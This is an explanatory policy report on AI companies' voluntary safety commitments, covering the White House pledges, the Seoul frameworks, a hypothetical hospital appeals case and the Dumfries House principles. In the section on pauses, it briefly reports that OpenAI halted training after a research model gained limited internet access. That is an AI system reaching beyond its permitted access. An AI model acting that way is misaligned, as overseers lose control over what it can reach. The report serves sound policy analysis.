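On the day of the launch, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates published an open letter asking the US Congress to pass a law. LaCasse says his proposals cover human oversight, children's safety and mandatory safety disclosures, with a standalone regulator to enforce the rules on major developers. The Dumfries House Principles also address human oversight and children's safety. Gates and the companies may agree on much of what AI should be like but disagree on whether anyone should be able to enforce it.

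### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. All six companies that Ditchley named in 2026 were among them, counting Google for Google DeepMind.

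In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments down into a detailed rubric of specific, observable actions and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

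These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company might guard its weights very well but say little about how, partly to avoid helping thieves, so 17% could easily understate the protection. A score can also overstate protection if a company describes a safety process in public but follows it carelessly. Nor do the scores show how much of the disclosure resulted from the promises. OpenAI might have published much of the same material anyway to please its customers or its own researchers.

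The study is still discouraging for the Dumfries House Principles. Named companies made the White House promises, which were specific enough to turn into a rubric, but the average company could publicly account for only about half of it. Wang and colleagues thought even some of these commitments were underspecified. A rubric would be much harder to write for the Dumfries House principle that burdens should be shared fairly. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they keep their public promises, in a form that others can verify.

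Naming the signatories also made it easier to start checking on them. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office to request a statement on the company's progress by a deadline in January. The center began by noting that Amazon had signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and an accord on AI in elections the following February. It added that a report covering every signatory was forthcoming. Someone writing to Amazon about the Dumfries House Principles could say only that people from the company had contributed to them, and Amazon could reply that it had not promised to follow them.

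### The Seoul frameworks

The promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most capable models. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (2024), the companies would state in each framework when a severe risk became intolerable and what they would do to stay below that threshold. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. No account of the 2026 principles describes commitments this definite.

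Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that agreed to the commitments, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia and three others joined later, bringing the total to 20. The companies were supposed to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

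METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two had signed later. About 60% of signatories had therefore published a framework, whether or not the later ones are included, though more may have done so since. All six companies that Ditchley named were among the 12, so the firms in the 2026 talks had a better record on this promise than the signatories as a whole.

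However, publishing a framework is easier than following it when a profitable model is about to cross a threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so the number of published frameworks doesn't show what a company would do in that situation.

The better argument for voluntary commitments may be that governments can copy them. Several people told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that such commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of a policy in action. Something like this happened with the Seoul frameworks. In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish similar frameworks, with fines for those that don't. This was easier to require because several companies had already written them.

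"Prudence at the frontier is common sense" would be hard to turn into law. The clause giving people a human to appeal to is a more promising model for legislation, because it describes something an institution either provides or doesn't.

### A patient appeals

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read referrals for a specialist rehabilitation programme and recommend which patients to accept. A doctor confirms each recommendation, so a person formally makes the decision. The appeal clause would still apply, because AI was involved in a highly consequential decision about someone's health.

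Sir John Lazar's list of engineering duties in Ditchley's announcement works reasonably well as a checklist here. The table lists each duty, and the evidence in the other two columns illustrates what it would involve. That evidence does not come from Lazar or the principles.

| Lazar's duty | What the hospital would have to show | What the developer would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be clear who is accountable at each stage, from design to decommissioning | The name of the clinician who hears appeals, and of the manager who can withdraw the system | Who answers for the design, for each update and for retiring old versions |
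| Test and verify | Results on the hospital's own past patients, obtained before it relied on the system | Results for different groups of patients, including those for whom the system does worst |
| Monitor the system as it evolves | Yearly numbers of refusals, appeals and reversals | A record of every update and its effect on errors |
| Be equipped to intervene | Cases in which a reversal came early enough for the patient to benefit | A working override, and logs that let a reviewer see what the system relied on |

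The hospital would also have to tell patients that it had used AI and how to appeal. Otherwise, the number of appeals might be low only because patients didn't know these things.

Even with good notices, appeals catch only some mistakes, partly because ill people often don't have the energy to fight a decision. Suppose the hospital refuses 1,000 patients in a year, 20 of them appeal, and the reviewer reverses 10 refusals. A second doctor then re-examines a random 100 of the 980 unchallenged refusals and judges 10 of them wrong. At that rate, about 98 of the 980 would be mistaken, nearly ten times as many as the appeals uncovered. A hospital that took the clause seriously would therefore also audit refusals that nobody appealed, which goes beyond what the clause is reported to call for.

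The most obvious failure would be a patient asking for a person when the hospital has nobody to offer. A reviewer might also see only the system's score and uphold every refusal, or hear the appeal too late for rehabilitation to help. The developer could cause any of these failures by selling a product without usable logs or an override, and the hospital could cause them by giving one clinician ten minutes a week for appeals.

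Under the principles, nobody is responsible for checking any of this. In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals, the medicines regulator oversees software that counts as a medical device, and an ombudsman hears complaints that the health service has failed to resolve. Each could uncover a bad appeals process, but would be applying its own rules. If the hospital is public, a researcher or journalist would have a decent chance of getting its figures under freedom of information law. The developer, as a private company, would have no similar duty to answer.

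A refusal that does harm also raises the question of who pays. A health service patient in Britain normally has no contract with the company that built the system, so can't sue it for breach of contract. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Law Pod UK latest episode* (2026) describes a legal statement on liability for harms caused by AI, and a podcast discussion of why contractual liability is a difficult answer to them. On 10 September, a week before the meeting in Scotland, a national commission published a 119-page blueprint with 44 recommendations for regulating AI in the health service alone.

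The hospital probably never took part in the talks or welcomed the principles. If the developer had endorsed the appeal clause, a critic could quote it against the developer, but the developer could reply that hospitals run their own appeals. The principles would help most if the hospital wrote the clause into its purchasing contract and refused to buy a system without the logs and the override. The clause would then be enforceable, at least between the hospital and the seller.

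### Pauses that came first

Some companies had slowed down before 4 December, so the published principles do not explain those delays. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

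OpenAI's pause started three days after the meeting at Dumfries House. OpenAI said it paused because a research model had gained limited internet access, which was reason enough without the meeting. Amodei had argued for slowing down before he could have seen any draft. The confidential talks may have made his decision a little easier, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Later changes will also be hard to attribute to the principles, because the companies face pressure from Washington, their customers and their own staff. The best evidence would be a company citing a particular principle when it changed a product, especially if the change cost it money and no law required it. A new safety team at a developer in January would be weak evidence, since the White House deadlines already call for one.

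### Ditchley's plans and the G20

James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story" and said Ditchley would work with a range of partners to support international efforts to develop AI that serves humanity and the environment. He gave no dates, named no partners and did not say that Ditchley would track what the companies do. The Royal Academy of Engineering is a bit further along on sustainability, one part of the principles. Lazar said it was advising on sustainable AI and had that week published a guide to adopting AI sustainably.

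Ditchley could follow up on the principles without becoming a regulator. It could invite the same companies back after a year, ask each for a short public note on what it had changed because of the principles, and publish the replies with the names of companies that sent none. This would fit its habit of bringing people together and the King's hope that the relationships formed during the work would last. One reason to give the job to another organisation is that it might annoy the companies whose goodwill Ditchley needs for its next discussion.

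Any binding rules would have to come from governments. Andy Burnham's plan for a global agreement on AI is a government effort, separate from the King's initiative. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and according to the Associated Press, Burnham wants leaders to ratify the agreement at their summit in Manchester that November.

Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that Burnham also warned that waiting for the November summit would be too slow. He presumably wants governments to settle the main terms earlier and confirm them at the Manchester summit.

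Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken an agreement. The Dumfries House talks offer limited help with this, because no Chinese company is known to have taken part. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so even a strong agreement in Manchester would bind companies only after national governments wrote it into law.
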